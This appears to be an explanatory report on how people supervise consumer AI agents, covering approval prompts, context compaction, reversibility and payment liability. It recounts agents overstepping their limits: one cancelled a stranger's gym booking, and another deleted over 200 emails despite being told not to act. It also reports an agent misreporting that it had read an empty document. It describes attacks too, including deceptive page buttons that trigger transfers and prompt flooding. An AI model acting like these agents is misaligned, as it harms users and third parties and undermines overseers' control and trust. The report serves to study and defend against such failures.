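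Andrew asked the agent to put the other person back. According to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, the agent replied, "Bad news – I can't add them back," and gave technical reasons to do with authorisation. The software apparently let one member cancel another's place but not restore it. Andrew later had the agent write to the software's supplier about the flaw.

Andrew had asked whether something was possible, but the agent went ahead and did it. The agent called the cancellation a test, but the booking belonged to a real person. Andrew gained little, because two people were still ahead of him.

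ASD used this case to illustrate specification gaming, a shortcut that meets the goal but not the intention. Andrew's stated goal was a higher place on the list. Cancelling a stranger's reservation gave him one, and his request didn't rule that out because few people would think to mention it. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) makes the general point that an AI trained to pursue a goal doesn't automatically acquire human judgment about acceptable means. Security expert Bruce Schneier had been using similar stories as hypothetical examples in his talks about "AI genies".

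ASD adds that ambiguous instructions, poorly enforced boundaries and exploitable software flaws make such actions more likely. The gym's software had at least one serious flaw. Niusha Shafiabady, a professor at Australian Catholic University, told Information Age that the AI hadn't created the vulnerability and had only found it faster than a person would.

The story warrants some caution. Andrew works for a company that sells AI products to other businesses, and many readers online doubted his account. ASD published its notice a day after ABC's report and relied on it. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, said the same thing could happen with any agent software, but that the latest models from leading companies "will usually reject such kinds of behaviour". Andrew reportedly used one of Anthropic's Claude models, though nobody has specified which.

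### A researcher's deleted email

Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, works on making AI systems do what people intend. In early 2026 she tried OpenClaw on a small test inbox, where it worked well for weeks. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* notes that this success earned her trust.

Yue then connected her main inbox. She asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to". It deleted more than 200 emails, according to TechBriefly (2026). Krebs on Security describes screenshots Yue posted of her messages ordering it to stop. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini, in her words, "like I was defusing a bomb".

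The agent later apologised and promised that it wouldn't happen again, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. Unless the software stored that promise somewhere safer than the conversation, the agent could lose it in the same way as the original instruction.

Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake". Ahmed (2026) explains in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* that her main inbox was too large for the instructions that had worked in the trial. When a conversation approaches the maximum amount of text a model can process, the software replaces the earlier part with a summary. The NCSC warned that this process, called compaction, can lose important rules.

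A small inbox may never trigger compaction, so weeks of testing on one wouldn't have exposed the problem. Starting with small tasks is good advice because it limits the damage while a user learns what the agent does, but she can't learn from them whether the agent will still follow her rules on a much larger job.

### How a rule gets lost

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They gave an agent tools to list, read and delete emails, asked it to suggest which emails to delete, and told it not to act until they said so. Once the conversation exceeded 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it. The agent then received a scripted message, such as "continue", that told it to carry on but did not approve any deletions.

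In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted anything before compaction, but in 30 of them it deleted email without approval afterwards. When the researchers repeated the rule straight after compaction, the number fell to 13.

The summary had kept the rule in only 25 of the 100 sessions. Of the 75 sessions where the rule was lost, 28 ended in deletions (37%), compared with two of the 25 where it survived (8%). Losing the rule therefore explains most of the deletions. But the agent sometimes broke the rule even when it was still in the text, so a user who repeats her instructions reduces the risk without eliminating it.

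The researchers also tested 15 rules in ordinary chats, tasks that used other software, and long research projects. On average, the summaries kept only 17% of the rules. The results varied a lot, and one newer model, GPT-5.4-mini, kept between 6.7% and 98% depending on the test. Summaries of shorter conversations kept more of the rules. In one set of tests, about 90% survived when the text was 10,000 tokens long.

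Compaction is less likely to lose the task itself than the user's conditions on how to do it. *Lost in Context Compaction* describes summaries as designed to keep the objective, the work so far and the next steps. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that, in real sessions with coding agents, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do six times more often than descriptions of what to build. A user may therefore see the agent making steady progress on the right task and not know that it has lost her conditions.

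Wang and colleagues preserved more than 90% of rules through compaction by storing them separately and attaching them to each summary. Developers need to implement this method, but users can keep each task small, start a new conversation for it, and repeat any important rules when they return to it.

### Instructions in words and limits in software

Yue's instruction could protect her email only while it remained in the text and the model followed it. Read-only access would have blocked every deletion, even after the agent had lost the instruction.

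The same difference applies to stopping an agent. A typed "stop" is another instruction, which the agent may not read until it has finished several more steps, and may not follow. Quitting the program doesn't depend on the model following an instruction.

An enforced limit can also make a mistake easier to repair while still allowing the task. For example, ChatGPT can't bypass Gmail's trash, so if it deletes the wrong emails, the user can still find them there for a while.

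But users can't set a limit for everything. Andrew could hardly have found a setting that stopped his agent from cancelling other people's reservations. The gym's booking software should have prevented that, but it didn't. He could, however, have required the agent to get his approval before changing anything on the gym's system, or asked it only to tell him when a place became free.

Instructions in words are still worth giving. They can express preferences that no permission covers, such as "nothing too far from the station". Wang and colleagues' agent also followed its rule in every session until compaction. A reasonable approach is to rely on instructions where a mistake would be a nuisance, and on permissions where the user couldn't repair it.

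### How far an action can be undone

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for fully reversing an action:

- A complete record of how things were before must exist.
- The person or agent must be able to put things back without anyone else's help.
- Nobody outside must have seen, received or acted on the change.

The gym cancellation failed the second condition. The agent knew who had been first on the list but couldn't put them back. An email to the wrong person fails the third, because deleting the message doesn't make the recipient forget it.

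When an action cannot be fully reversed, an agent may still be able to compensate for it. *Task-State Governance* (2026) gives the example of sending a cancellation after a mistaken notification. Refunding a room booking is similar, since the user gets her money back but may have missed a cheaper room in the meantime.

The table sorts some everyday actions this way. The time limits are typical, and they vary between products and sellers.

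| Action | How far the user can undo it | Who bears the cost | How long the user has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a draft | Completely | Nobody | Until someone sends it |
| Moving a file | Completely, if she can find it | The user, in time | Usually as long as the file exists |
| Editing a shared document | Completely, if the service saved the old version | The user, and anyone whose later edits she loses | As long as the service keeps old versions |
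| Moving email to the trash | Completely | The user, in time | 30 days in Gmail |
| Deleting a file permanently | Only from a backup | The user, and anyone else who needed the file | As long as the backup lasts |
| Sending a message | Hardly at all, though she can send a correction | The user, the recipient and anyone the message discusses | Up to 30 seconds with Gmail's "Undo Send" |
| Making a refundable booking | Mostly, by cancelling | The user, if prices have risen | Until the seller's deadline |
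| Making a non-refundable payment | Only if the seller agrees or a dispute succeeds | Usually the user | The seller's or card issuer's time limit |
| Cancelling a stranger's booking | Only if the business restores it | The stranger | Until someone takes the place or the class begins |

An action can move from one row to another as time passes. If the woman's agent books a refundable room for her mother's birthday weekend, she can cancel it for free until the hotel's deadline. After that, the booking is effectively non-refundable. If an agent makes a booking overnight, much of a short cancellation period can pass before its user wakes up.

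Undoing one change can also destroy another. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a whole file to its earlier state erased anything a colleague had added since. A method that merged the two versions worked when the changes were in separate paragraphs, but left overlapping edits for a person to sort out. If the woman's agent ruins a shared packing list, she should check what her friend has added before restoring yesterday's version.

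People may find it hard to judge in advance which actions they can undo. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels, with AI help, for 536 operations that agents can carry out through other software. Of the 203 that do more than read, 115 (57%) were in the class that is hardest to undo. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the labels, again with AI help, only 75 of the new ratings matched the draft, and 67 were more pessimistic about undoing the operation. Much of the disagreement was about who might have seen a change and who could reverse it.

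An "undo" button can hide the fact that some actions can't be fully reversed. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends describing undo by its consequences, because reversing a command doesn't retrieve data that someone has already copied. *Task-State Governance* proposes a screen that shows which steps the software can and can't reverse. The screen would help most before the user approves a task, when she can still change her mind.

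### Stopping the agent and repairing the damage

Suppose the woman finds on Friday evening that her agent has booked the wrong weekend and emailed three friends about it, and is still working. Singapore's November advisory recommends that she stop the agent, disconnect it, check for changes and save the records, each of which takes some care.

1. **Stop the agent with a control, not a message.** She should use the app's stop or pause button. If the agent runs on her own computer, she can quit the program or turn the computer off. Stopping halfway can leave a job half done, such as an old booking cancelled with no new one in its place, so she should note what it was doing.
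2. **Revoke its access.** She should disconnect her email and calendar, sign the agent out of websites, and cancel any standing assignments. If it can use a card without her approval, she can freeze the card in her banking app.
3. **Save the evidence.** She needs her original instruction, the permissions that were on, the activity record and any receipts. Screenshots are enough.
4. **Check the accounts themselves.** The agent's own summary may be wrong. In one of Hu and colleagues' tests, OpenClaw reported reading a document that was in fact empty, then wrote a memo "based on" it. She should look in her sent mail, trash, archive, calendar and recent orders.
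5. **Start with whatever expires first.** A room that she can cancel free of charge until midnight should come before an email that will stay in the trash for a month.
6. **Contact the seller, then the bank.** A hotel may change the dates even on a non-refundable room, especially if she calls quickly. If she doesn't recognise a payment or suspects fraud, she should call the bank first.
7. **Tell the people affected.** Her friends may be about to buy train tickets for the wrong weekend.

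Andrew asked an agent to repair its own mistake, and it didn't work. An agent that misunderstood the first request may also misunderstand the second, and it would need its access back to attempt the repair. For anything important, the user should make the repairs or approve them one at a time.

Other people affected by an agent's action may not know there is anything to repair. *When Agents Act Unwatched* argues that they need a way to challenge the action that doesn't require access to the user's account. The person Andrew's agent removed could have complained to the gym, but only after noticing that they had lost their place.

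### When a shop's agent makes the mistake

People's legal rights depend heavily on whose agent made the mistake. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces consumer law, says in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that businesses are responsible for their AI agents in the same way as for their employees, even if another company built the agent. A business that breaks consumer law could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and might have to compensate customers.

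The CMA gives the example of a refund agent that overlooks a shop's extended returns policy. The shop is supposed to correct the agent quickly. The customer can ask for a member of staff and quote the policy, and doesn't have to show why the software got it wrong.

Which?, the UK consumer organisation, gives shoppers the same message. But Downes, in *I'm a consumer rights expert, here's what you should know*, points out that responsibility is less clear when a platform such as ChatGPT or Gemini directs someone to a fraudulent shop or misdescribes a product. She adds that nobody yet knows whether two payment protections cover purchases made within an AI platform. One is Section 75, a UK law that makes the credit card company share responsibility with the seller for items costing between £100 and £30,000. The other is chargeback, in which a bank tries to recover a card payment from the seller's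 bank.

Downes still recommends paying by credit card where possible, checking the returns policy first, and not saving card details with the shop. She wrote that fully autonomous agents weren't readily available in the UK, largely because payment rules require active consent at the point of sale. Dots have since become available in the UK, though without Wallet.

### When the user's own agent buys the wrong thing

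If the woman's agent books a room for the wrong weekend, she probably has no claim against the hotel beyond its cancellation terms, because the hotel sold what the agent ordered. UK law lets people change their minds about many online purchases, but generally not about hotel rooms for specific dates.

She might have a claim against the company that provides the agent. The CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) describes a hypothetical service that shops and switches suppliers for its customers. The CMA suggests safeguards including confirmation before high-risk actions, good records, and clear liability if the agent goes beyond the customer's instructions. These are illustrations for businesses, so they don't settle who would have to pay in a real dispute.

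Coyle (2026), in *When Artificial Intelligence Buys the Wrong Thing*, expects UK law to treat many of these errors as a service performed badly. The customer could then ask the company to perform the service again or reduce its price. Neither remedy would help much if an agent that costs £20 a month has booked a £400 room the customer can't cancel.

Her bank would instead ask whether she authorised the payment. Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations, people usually give consent when they authenticate a payment, for example with a PIN or fingerprint. It doesn't matter that an AI system chose the product and filled in the form. If she approved the room with her fingerprint without noticing the date, she still authorised the payment.

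If the customer didn't authorise the payment, the bank must refund her unless it can show fraud or gross negligence on her part. It must also generally refund her if the rules required strong authentication and the bank didn't apply it. Giving an agent free use of a card could weaken her case. Coyle cites a Financial Ombudsman decision indicating that payments may count as authorised when someone has given another person unrestricted access to their card and PIN.

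Someone who gives an agent a budget of £100 a month hasn't approved any particular purchase, as the law firm Pinsent Masons points out, so it is unclear which payments would count as unauthorised. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) describes an agent that pays a genuine invoice twice after misreading an update. No criminal is involved and the agent has permission to pay invoices, but its user didn't want to pay that one twice.

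Fraud creates another gap. UK banks reimburse many people whom criminals trick into sending a bank transfer, but the reimbursement rules are designed for cases where the criminal deceives a person. Coyle warns that if a criminal deceives the agent instead, the payment may still count as authorised even though the user made no decision at the time.

In July the British government published HM Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026), which asks how the rules on consent, authentication and liability should adapt to payments by agents, according to the law firm Linklaters. In the US, Regulation E covers electronic transfers such as debit card payments, but it is unclear who is liable under that rule when an agent misinterprets an instruction, a question raised in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Trigger New Payments Regulatory Questions*.

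The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must implement by December 2026, treats software as a product and makes some claims easier to prove. But it doesn't cover purely financial losses, so it wouldn't help someone whose agent booked the wrong room.

In April, American Express introduced protection for purchases made by agents, according to The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*. Even without such protection, a credit card is usually a better choice than a debit card or bank transfer. Coyle explains that card issuers commonly suspend or reverse a disputed credit card charge while they investigate. With a debit card or bank transfer, the money has already left the customer's account, and she has to try to get it back.

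## How well people supervise agents through approval prompts

Seven of the nine official warnings compared earlier tell people to require human approval for some of an agent's actions, or at least to consider it. An approval prompt protects a user only if she denies the actions she wouldn't want, but in experiments people approve many such actions.

An approval prompt gives users control and a chance to step in. A primer from the Social Science Research Council, based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, says people also need to know what an agent can do and see what it is doing. Users have to learn this from experience and whatever the prompt shows.

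### Three ways to decide what an agent may do

Suppose the woman's agent is booking her train and is about to add travel insurance. With per-action approval, it stops and asks her, as it does before every action. With automated review, other software (usually an AI model) checks the action first and may decide without asking her, as Muse's Sentinel does. With standing rules, she has decided in advance that the agent may always spend money, must ask first, or may never spend any.

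Products often combine several safeguards. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's Operator asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch it on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks.

Standing rules can reduce the number of prompts without handing the decisions to another AI model, but they require the user to decide on actions she hasn't seen yet.

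### A simulated day with 18 actions

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared the three approaches in August 2026 with 113 US adults who didn't work in the software industry.

Each participant supervised a simulated assistant through the same scripted day, with an inbox to sort in the morning, a trip to the airport in the afternoon and some planning in the evening. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were part of the job, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for, such as trying to buy a $25 lounge pass and to read the user's private messages.

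One group approved or denied all 18 actions. For the second group, an AI model had reviewed the actions beforehand, allowing eight and passing ten to the participant, including all seven overreach actions. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions outside those categories ran automatically. All three groups saw the same plain descriptions of the actions.

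| | Per-action approval | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent deciding, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Even the people who decided on every action let about 40% of the overreach through. After statistical adjustment, those with standing rules blocked 20 percentage points less than the per-action group (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the automated-review group, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

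The standing rules did little because most of them were "ask". Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The 35 people in this group faced 245 overreach actions in total. Their rules blocked 31 automatically, let 15 run, and sent 199 to an approval prompt. Participants approved 133 of those 199, which accounts for most of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead.

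Choosing "ask" only postpones the decision, though it looks like a cautious middle option. A "never" rule for private information would have stopped the assistant from reading bank transactions and private messages without blocking anything the job required. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. They couldn't have known what the day would involve, but someone planning a weekend by the sea can often predict what the task will need. Finding a hotel doesn't require her bank transactions, so she can choose "never" for those and keep "ask" for payments.

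People also approved actions they had earlier said they didn't want. Before the simulation, participants answered questions about similar actions. In the standing-rules group, 56 prompts concerned an overreach action that the same person had said the assistant should never take. Participants approved 24 of those prompts.

The table shows how often each group approved each overreach action when a prompt appeared.

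| Overreach action | Per-action approval | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
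| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

Whether the call to the airport should count as overreach is debatable, since many people would be glad of it. The pattern is the same without it, with approval rates of 32%, 40% and 61% for the other six actions together.

Yan didn't ask people why they approved these actions. People who had just written rules may have assumed the rules had already screened out anything bad. The comparison is also a little uneven, because people with standing rules saw prompts only for the kinds of action they had set to "ask".

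Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control, with no reliable difference between the groups, so feeling in control is a poor sign that a supervision arrangement is working.

The study has several limits. It took people about 11 minutes, and none of their own money, files or messages were at risk, so they may have clicked more freely than they would at home. But they also hadn't had months to get bored with the prompts. There was no attacker, and every prompt described the action accurately. Yan first assigned people to the three groups at random, but later recruited more people only for the standing-rules group. Among the earlier recruits alone, the gap between standing rules and per-action approval was 25 points, though only 16 of them had used standing rules. Narrower rules might work better than the study's four broad categories. For instance, a user could allow messages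 to one friend and require approval for messages to anyone else.

### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

An earlier experiment with an older agent gives a more favourable picture of supervision. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied dark patterns, which are designs that push people into choices they might not otherwise make. The researchers built 16 websites, each with one dark pattern, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing the user's data or a false claim that an offer is about to end.

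Twenty-two people were asked to complete eight tasks by themselves and another eight while supervising Operator. In the supervised tasks, they watched a recording of Operator and could pause it, approve by letting it continue, or disagree by skipping the rest.

On average across the 16 designs, people avoided the manipulation 72% of the time when working alone and 85% of the time when supervising Operator. The paper's text reports an improvement on 14 designs, but its results table shows an improvement on 10, a tie on 4 where everyone avoided the manipulation in both conditions, and a decline on 2. About 11 people faced each design in each condition, so one person could change a result by about 9 percentage points.

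Some of this improvement probably came from Operator itself. When the researchers tested it without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the 16 manipulations and stopped to ask for confirmation on the other five. Those five were also the ones on which its supervisors did worst:

| Manipulation | People who avoided it alone | People who avoided it while supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Settings chosen in advance | 33% | 80% |
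| Confusingly worded questions | 45% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Disguised information | 20% | 33% |
| Registration that only seems to be required | 40% | 25% |

Operator left people to make the decisions it couldn't safely make alone, and they often found those decisions hard too. Some participants accepted the registration page as normal because so many websites they had used required an account.

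Supervision worked best when people were suspicious of anything unexpected. They often ended a task when Operator did something odd, such as skipping the terms and conditions, and so avoided manipulations they hadn't recognised. This habit is useful even for people who know nothing about dark patterns.

But people also tended to look only at what the agent was looking at. One participant said of the other products on a page, "I did not even see other ones." Someone whose agent proposes one hotel may check that hotel carefully and miss a cheaper room next door. Thirteen of the 22 participants had to guess why Operator had made a choice, because the screen showed its actions but not its reasons.

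People can improve an agent's work as well as prevent harm. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites studies of three systems in which people and agents together performed better than agents alone. However, Tang and colleagues' participants watched one short task at a time and had nothing else to do. Someone with a Dot may be cooking when she gets a prompt about a task she set three days earlier.

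### How approving becomes a habit

Habituation is the tendency to respond less to something that keeps happening without consequences. If the woman's agent asks permission to open a calendar, read a hotel page and save a note, she learns that tapping "Allow" is safe. She may then approve the fortieth prompt before reading it, and that prompt may be a request to book the non-refundable room. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue.

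The best usage data comes from programmers. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), people who use Claude Code, its agent for writing software, approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, so the high rate isn't alarming in itself. But a quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts switched off, and 62% of users have switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for commands that can run other programs. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude Code run a whole session without approvals about 20% of the time, and this share rises with experience.

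Anthropic also tested how well people catch dangerous commands. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated review, blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

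Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less about damage. Still, a drop from 17% to 5% is what one would expect from habituation. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Many people will therefore see far fewer prompts whether or not they follow the official advice.

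Automated review looks much better here than in Yan's study, probably because auto mode can block a suspicious action, after which Claude usually looks for a safer way or asks the user directly. The model in Yan's study could only allow an action or refer it to the participant. It referred all seven overreach actions, and participants approved 46% of them. The two systems also reviewed different kinds of action. A model may be good at recognising a command that would destroy someone's files, but it can't determine whether the woman would like a lounge pass.

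In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect over a longer period. They studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects, covering 11,429 reviews over about seven months. The reviewers approved 27.9% of the code in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. They also wrote 22% fewer comments on each piece of code. Their approval of code written by people fell over the same period, so they weren't becoming more lenient generally.

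The agents may also have improved, which would make it reasonable to approve more of their code. Yu and colleagues didn't measure code quality directly. They favour habituation as the explanation because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments. But reviewers would also have less to say about better code, so the study can't show which explanation is right.

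Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) likewise described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. Switching prompts off can lead to harm. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents harming people's files, and in 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they don't show how often agents harm files.

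More prompts can make a user less safe if they use up the attention she needs for the important ones. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats reviewers' attention as a limited resource and argues that a system should limit how often it prompts them. It also warns of flooding attacks, in which an attacker triggers dozens of harmless prompts that could wear the user down before the harmful one appears.

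### When to ask

If people can check only a few things carefully, the timing of those checks matters. For *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) first watched eight people supervise real agents. Seven disliked having to wait until the agent finished. When a result was wrong, participants usually reviewed the steps from the beginning, corrected the first mistake, and had the agent redo everything after it.

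This makes early mistakes slow to fix. In the researchers' shopping task, the agent got each step right 87.5% of the time and needed eight steps. If mistakes are independent, it would get all eight right only about 34% of the time (0.875^8). Each step took 20 seconds. If the agent made a mistake at step two and the user noticed at step eight, it had to redo seven steps, which took 140 seconds, compared with two steps and 40 seconds if she noticed at step three.

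Zhou and colleagues built a model to set when an agent should pause, based on the time spent on checks and the time spent redoing work. They tested it with 48 people, who supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took 13.5% less time with checks along the way than with one check at the end (an average of 229 seconds versus 265). Checks along the way cut the time by about 29% when the mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred checks along the way.

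The study measured time, so it doesn't show that these checks prevent harm. The simulated agents made a mistake in six of every seven tasks, which probably kept people alert. Agents that make fewer mistakes need fewer checks, but more of their prompts are harmless, and people can get used to approving them. A schedule based only on time could also skip a check just before a payment. The researchers suggest adding mandatory checks for high-stakes actions in future versions.

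People can also review an agent's plan before it starts. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, had 48 people supervise agents on live websites in four ways. Agents took fewer problematic actions when supervision was organised around a plan. But planning did less to help people stop a problematic action once it was visible, which depended on whether they could recognise that they needed to make a decision.

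People seem to review plans more carefully than single actions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those users may just want a different plan, but they have still read enough of the proposed one to decide that.

For the weekend by the sea, two checks would cover most of the risk. The agent could show the woman its plan once it has chosen a date, before it searches for hotels, because she is more likely to remember her mother's birthday when looking at a date than at a payment page. It could ask again before it pays. She can request the first check in her instruction ("show me the dates before you look for hotels"), but should use the product's settings to require the second, since the agent could lose or ignore an instruction.

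### What a prompt needs to show

Some prompts give people almost no information to judge by. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval designs, points out that a bare "Allow this action?" leaves the user to guess what they are approving. Technical detail can be just as unhelpful, because a short, familiar-looking command can start a program that does almost anything. In 31 of the 290 reports of harmed files, a prompt showed the agent's proposed command but not what it would do to the user's files.

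To make a real decision about the hotel, the woman needs five pieces of information:

| Information | What the prompt could show | A problem she might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | The company receiving the payment and its web address | The site only resembles the hotel's |
| Amount | The full price, including taxes and fees | The trip will cost more than $600 |
| Data | Her name, home address and card details | The site also wants a copy of her passport |
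| Reversibility | No refund after booking | She can't change the date later |
| Fit with her request | She asked for a weekend next month, and the agent chose this one | It is her mother's birthday |

Drawing on practitioners' experiences, *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that prompts show whether the user can recover from an action. Of the five, whether the action fits the user's request may be the most neglected. Yan's prompts showed the recipient, amount or data involved, but not that the user had never asked for a lounge pass.

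The information in a prompt also has to be true. An agent may write its own description of what it is about to do, or copy the label from a button on a web page. An attacker who controls the page can then influence what the user reads. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to save a bank transfer as a draft. The page's "Save draft" button actually sends 5,000 to a criminal's account, but an ordinary prompt might show only "Save draft. Approve?"

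Their proposed card works like this:

1. Before the agent clicks, the browser reads the details of the real action from the web page's form, including the recipient and the amount, and ignores the button's label.
2. It checks whether the user mentioned that recipient and amount in her instruction.
3. It displays the result outside the web page, where the page can't change or cover it. If something doesn't match the instruction, the card carries a warning. The most prominent button is "Deny".
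4. If she approves, the browser compares the outgoing request with what she saw, and cancels it if the recipient or amount has changed.

The researchers tested the card on 13 attacks designed to look harmless and 11 legitimate tasks, using several AI models. An ordinary prompt reduced the attacks' success rate only slightly, from 78% of trials with no prompt to 72%. No attacks succeeded with the card. Agents completed about as many legitimate tasks with the card (78%) as without any prompt (80%).

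But the researchers tested the card with a simulated user who denied every action whose card carried a warning. The 0% therefore shows that the card identified the attacks, but it is weak evidence of how often a real person would refuse them. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, even though the text they were shown was accurate. The card would probably help a careful user a lot and a hurried one less, although making "Deny" the easiest choice might help both.

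The card also leaves out information the woman needs. It shows the recipient, the amount and any file the agent is about to upload, but not whether she can undo the action. If her agent tried to book the wrong weekend at a hotel she had named, for a price she had agreed to, the card would show no warning and let her confirm with a single tap. A note on the card that the agent had chosen the date would make her more likely to catch the mistake.

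## What people believe about the agents they use

People's beliefs about an agent may help explain why they approve actions they don't want. If the woman planning her weekend by the sea assumes her agent would have mentioned any clash, she has little reason to check the date. Researchers have begun to study these beliefs, but mostly in small groups of people who are younger or more technical than the average user of Muse or a Dot.

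### First-time users

Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, watched 31 people use an agent for the first time. Most of them used chatbots often. In one-hour video calls, each person used Operator or Manus, another general-purpose agent, for two of three tasks: planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development. They talked through what they were thinking as they worked.

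Many participants weren't sure what the agent could do, how much detail it needed, or what they should do while it worked. The researchers describe "prompt gambling", in which people hesitate to send a prompt because they don't know what the agent will do with it. Some typed only the first step of a task, planning to give the rest later, and the agent treated that step as the whole job. Others wrote long prompts to keep the agent from going astray.

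The products gave few clear cues about what the agents could do, so people worked it out from the results. One participant expected to supply the source material for her slides and was pleased to find that the agent had done the research. Learning this way does little harm with slides, since anyone can delete a bad set. It could do much more harm if a user asks an agent to plan a weekend and finds out only afterward that the agent has also paid for it.

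People also misread the controls. Operator sometimes prompted users to "Take Over" its browser and sign in to Google Slides. One participant thought this meant they had to make the slides themselves and complained that Operator was "throwing the job back at me".

Fourteen of the 31 participants ran into at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent as a suspected bot. Operator generally froze without an error message, and many people didn't realise that it had failed. Others blamed the website, their computer's security settings or themselves. Participants still liked the agents, with average usability scores between about 70 and 91 out of 100, depending on the agent and the task.

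The study was limited to US participants, 23 of whom were men, and to simple tasks that the researchers knew the agents could do. They didn't compare agents with chatbots, so they can't say which problems are specific to agents. Newer products may also be clearer, since Muse and Dots have permission settings that explain some of what the agent may do.

### Citations and self-blame

In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 students in London while they used the Copilot chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser. The students researched the health effects of a cooking ingredient and planned a weekend trip with transport, a museum and a restaurant. Copilot only answered questions, so the study shows what people may believe when they first try an agent, but not how they supervise one.

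The students knew that AI can make things up, and commonly said they would check anything with real consequences. But when Copilot cited a website, most felt they didn't need to look any further. One student asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme, opened a cited page and assumed it was reliable because it came from an NHS trust. The page, which used "thyme" as part of a mnemonic, taught people how to talk to someone in distress. The student didn't notice this until the interviewer asked what the page was about.

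Students who wanted to check an answer often chose a web search, although they thought Copilot had already used one to answer. A second search can still help, but it may lead back to the same inaccurate page.

An agent's activity record might reassure people the way a citation does, though Seymour and colleagues didn't test this. The woman could see a tidy list of steps with a link to the hotel's confirmation and never open the link to check the date.

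When Copilot gave a poor answer, students frequently blamed their own wording. Some put as much detail as possible into a prompt because they thought this would produce a detailed answer, while others split their request into short prompts because they thought Copilot would miss details in a long one. They had picked up these ideas from trial and error, friends and social media, and none mentioned guidance from the company that makes Copilot. Official safety advice may have similar trouble reaching people.

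These students may trust citations more than most people do, since universities teach them to rely on references. Seventeen of the 20 were women, and their average age was 25.

### People who use agents at work

Software practitioners have more experience with agents. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, researchers interviewed 18 of them between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, mostly to see whether others recognised what the interviewees had described. The first three rows of the table cover all 115 respondents, and the other rows cover the 107 who answered questions about permissions.

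| What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Fully understanding what the agent does | 73.0% |
| Reviewing the agent's changes by hand | 73.9% |
| Doubting that an agent was doing what it claimed | 62.6% |
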